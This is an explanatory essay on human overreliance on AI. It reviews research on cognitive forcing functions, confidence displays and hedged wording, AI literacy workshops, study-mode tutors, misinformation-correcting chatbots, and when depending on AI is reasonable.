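Some designs, which researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*, make people think before they can accept an AI system's answer. For example, the system can withhold its recommendation until the user has committed to her own answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements.

Answering first also shows people where to look for errors, and it helps most when they already know the subject. Suppose a chatbot and a pharmacist each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions about drug pairs correctly, with independent errors. In 100 questions, they disagree on 9.5, including 4.75 of the chatbot's 5 errors, so the pharmacist finds a chatbot error in half of the disagreements she looks into. A patient who is right 70% of the time disagrees with the chatbot on 32 questions, including only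 3.5 of its errors, so the patient would have to look into about nine disagreements to find each error.

In the best-known early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people tended to like and trust a design less when they did better with it. The benefit went mainly to people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

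Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of three forcing functions reduced the AI's influence on biased judgements, and they were particularly ineffective for people with a low need for cognition. A designer can make people wait or type an answer but can't make them think about it, so forced effort may help least the people who are most likely to accept an answer without thought.

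How well these methods work also depends on what people are asked to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. An AI produced a plan of the steps it would take and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both seemed no better and may have been worse.

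Yet users thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two designs by asking its customers would probably pick the less effective one.

Ghosh and colleagues measured overreliance while people had access to the AI, not what they could do afterwards. They cite earlier designs that leave out part of an explanation, or contrast the AI's choice with a plausible alternative, and report that in some cases these also supported longer-term learning. In another experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing all of it reduced it more, perhaps because people had more to check.

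People seem to overestimate how well they will hold back from using AI when the software doesn't force them to think first. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected to use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but participants who did the tasks used it on 47%. On the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. Advice to "try it yourself first" may therefore change people's intentions more than their habits.

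Forcing functions are also awkward for everyday writing, where people don't want to be interrupted. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tried the gentler method of telling people about values the AI might have. According to its title, this made them rely on the AI less. But relying less on AI is an improvement only if people keep its good suggestions and reject its bad ones, which is hard to measure in writing because there is often no single right answer.

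### Probabilities, hedges and links

A chatbot could help people decide when to check its answers by showing its confidence in each one. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 100 students solved visual puzzles. Those who saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer corrected 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a written explanation, though with 20 people in each group the gap could be due to chance. On the LSAT questions, students who saw probabilities scored no better than those who saw only the AI's answer. ChatGPT-5 had often given very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so seeing them gave students little warning.

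Hedged wording can also help. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people are less likely to accept a wrong answer that begins "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the exact phrasing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that it hedges on half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, it would hedge on an average of 2.5 wrong ones and 9.5 right ones. A patient who calls a pharmacist about every hedged answer would make 12 calls and catch half the errors. But she may be less careful with the other 88 answers, which include the other 2.5 errors. If the chatbot hedged equally often whether it was right or wrong, its hedges would not help her decide which answers to check.

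Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if a computer had used the probabilities, accepting the AI's answer when one option was much more probable than the others and otherwise keeping the student's. Accuracy on the puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. They calculated this from answers they had already collected, so it needs a new test. Even if the gain holds up, it would not make the students better at judging the AI.

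Links to sources let people check for themselves. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes earlier research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions, while sources encouraged them to accept right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

However, people have to look at the sources. In the video experiment, people rarely checked the assistant's answers even though they had the evidence at hand. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases a language model had invented. Lawyers know how to look up a case, so these citations should have been easy to check. A link that nobody opens may increase overreliance by making an answer look well supported.

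### Teaching people how AI goes wrong

Lessons in *AI literacy* cover how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them well. Schools could teach this to everyone, and the knowledge might carry over from one chatbot to the next.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong, then practised judging and improving prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important information.

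| | Workshop, 76 pupils | No workshop, 40 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better marks. These results are encouraging for two hours of teaching, but the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random. They also left out 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. All the pupils had the chatbot during the test, so the results don't show whether they learned more science. The workshop didn't cover when to avoid AI or how to check facts elsewhere, which would do more to keep pupils from depending on it.

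Knowing about AI doesn't guarantee that people judge their own work well. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people answer 20 LSAT questions with ChatGPT-4o. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample of people without AI averaged 9.5. Those who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores by more. A second experiment with 452 people, which offered payment for accurate self-assessment, found the same general pattern.

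Participants' self-rated technical knowledge was only weakly correlated with overestimation. The correlation was 0.21, so differences in rated knowledge accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation (0.21² ≈ 0.04). People who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their scores. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' reports about themselves did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. Fernandes and colleagues didn't train anyone, so their result can't show that lessons make people overconfident.

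In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, researcher Robin Welsch says that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. A patient who knows how a language model picks its next word still can't tell whether it is right about a drug such as verapamil. It might help her more to answer twenty questions with a chatbot and then see which ones she got wrong.

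### Tutors and study modes

Tutoring is meant to improve students' own abilities, and the tutor that gave hints in the Turkish schools did this no better than ordinary practice. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which beginners had to explain their reasoning step by step before they received AI-written code. This kept them engaged and stopped them from just copying the code.

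Some commercial chatbots now have a similar study mode, which asks guiding questions before giving an answer. The Turkish result doesn't carry over directly, because those students had only the version they were assigned, while a student at home can usually switch study mode off when she gets stuck. Since people use AI more than they expect to, many students who plan to stay in study mode may switch it off. A fair trial would give some students a chatbot with an optional study mode, some an ordinary chatbot and some no AI, and test them all later without help. The results for the study-mode group would include students who switched the mode off.

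Students' ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students may learn least from the features they like best. Smooth conversation and instant answers make the material feel easy, and people tend to mistake that feeling for understanding. The argument draws on older research showing that students choose comfortable but ineffective ways to study. If the argument is right, a company that adjusts its tutor to raise user ratings could gradually turn it back into an ordinary chatbot.

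### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Other AI tools try to improve people's beliefs by arguing with them. In a study by Costello and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%, and the effect lasted. The chatbot had no such effect when it tried to persuade people without giving them evidence. But losing one false belief doesn't necessarily make someone better at judging other claims.

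*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn to judge for themselves. Over four weeks, 67 people took part in three sessions. In each session, they judged whether pictures with news headlines were real or fabricated, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot got wrong.

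| Change in accuracy | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before (average of the sessions) | +21.3 |
| Before using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 (could be chance) |
| On new items after using it, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |

When people started with the wrong answer, the chatbot persuaded them to change it in 81% of conversations. But a month of these conversations didn't make people better at spotting fabricated news on their own, and they became worse at it immediately after using the chatbot.

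The results are stronger evidence that people failed to learn than that the chatbot harmed them. No group did the sessions without AI, so people might have done worse in the last session because they were bored or the items were harder. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause. The smaller drop at the start of sessions also suggests that people mostly recovered between them. The later decline came almost entirely from fabricated items. Accuracy on real items barely changed, so people weren't simply becoming more willing to call everything real, which would have raised it.

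The researchers also compared what the chatbot did in each conversation with how well participants judged fabricated items before the AI's help. Guiding questions were associated with better judgement, and giving away the answer at the start was associated with worse judgement. But participants' accuracy may have shaped the conversations, rather than the other way round, because they judged the items before discussing them and the chatbot tried to change their minds only if they were wrong. The results therefore may not show that questions teach people more than answers do.

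### Proposals without trials

Marchal and colleagues propose *knowledge sanctuaries*, protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them as a reference for judging AI output. Marchal and colleagues also suggest that an assistant could ask a user what she thinks of her essay's structure instead of offering to write the essay. They don't report a trial of either proposal.

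A sanctuary could make AI systems easier to check and replace, much as the pharmacist's interaction database does now, but it wouldn't give anyone practice. The people who maintain it would still have to judge new claims as medicine changes, and they could lose that ability if they did the rest of their work with AI. A hospital might therefore also need to set aside cases for its staff to work through without AI.

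Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, think the danger comes from unstructured delegation, not from handing mental work to a machine as such. They want designers to treat a person and her AI as one system in which each checks the other, for example by requiring the AI to justify its claims, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. Their proposal is also untested, and the trials of explanations and probabilities suggest that such requirements will help with some tasks and not others. The cap on AI accuracy that Acemoglu and colleagues analysed exists only in a mathematical model.

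### Aids that build ability

The more promising aids make people form their own judgement and then find out how good it was. Go professionals do this when they try a move and check how the program rates it. The Turkish students did some of this when they had to turn a hint into a solution. The fact-checking chatbot also had people answer first, but it then persuaded them of the right verdict, so they had little need to work out why they had been wrong. People probably need to do some work after answering, too.

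An aid can help people catch errors without teaching them the subject, as long as it makes checking an answer easier than solving the problem from scratch. The LSAT explanations seem to have done this, but the explanations of visual puzzles didn't. Aids are most likely to increase dependency when they give people a finished answer and a reason to feel sure of it.

This comparison draws on very different tasks and people, so it is a reasonable but untested guess. An aid that works now may also stop working. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a better AI puts more people on course to lose their skill, so the same amount of independent practice may protect fewer of them.

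### When to accept dependency

Keeping an ability takes time, and sometimes it leaves other people worse off. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, the software raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate by 7.6 percentage points. If they practised without it in one procedure out of five, they would find a polyp of at least 5 mm in about 1.5 fewer procedures per 100 (20 × 0.076). The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so on these figures they could practise without it and their detection rate would not fall.

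Depending on an AI is often the better choice when it is reliable on the questions people bring to it, someone independent keeps testing it, and people have another source if it fails. The patient who asks about verapamil has little reason to study pharmacology if her pharmacy has tested its chatbot and a pharmacist will answer the phone. Dependency also makes more sense when the skill the AI replaces is narrow, like mental arithmetic, and people don't need that skill to judge the AI.

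Depending on an AI system can be reasonable for one person but dangerous if everyone does it at once. If a patient can safely depend on a chatbot, that is partly because some pharmacists don't. A pharmacy chain might let most of its staff rely on the software while a smaller group works out answers before consulting it, looks for its errors and trains new colleagues. The right size for that group depends on how much work it would have to take over if the software failed, and how long the other staff would need to relearn that work.
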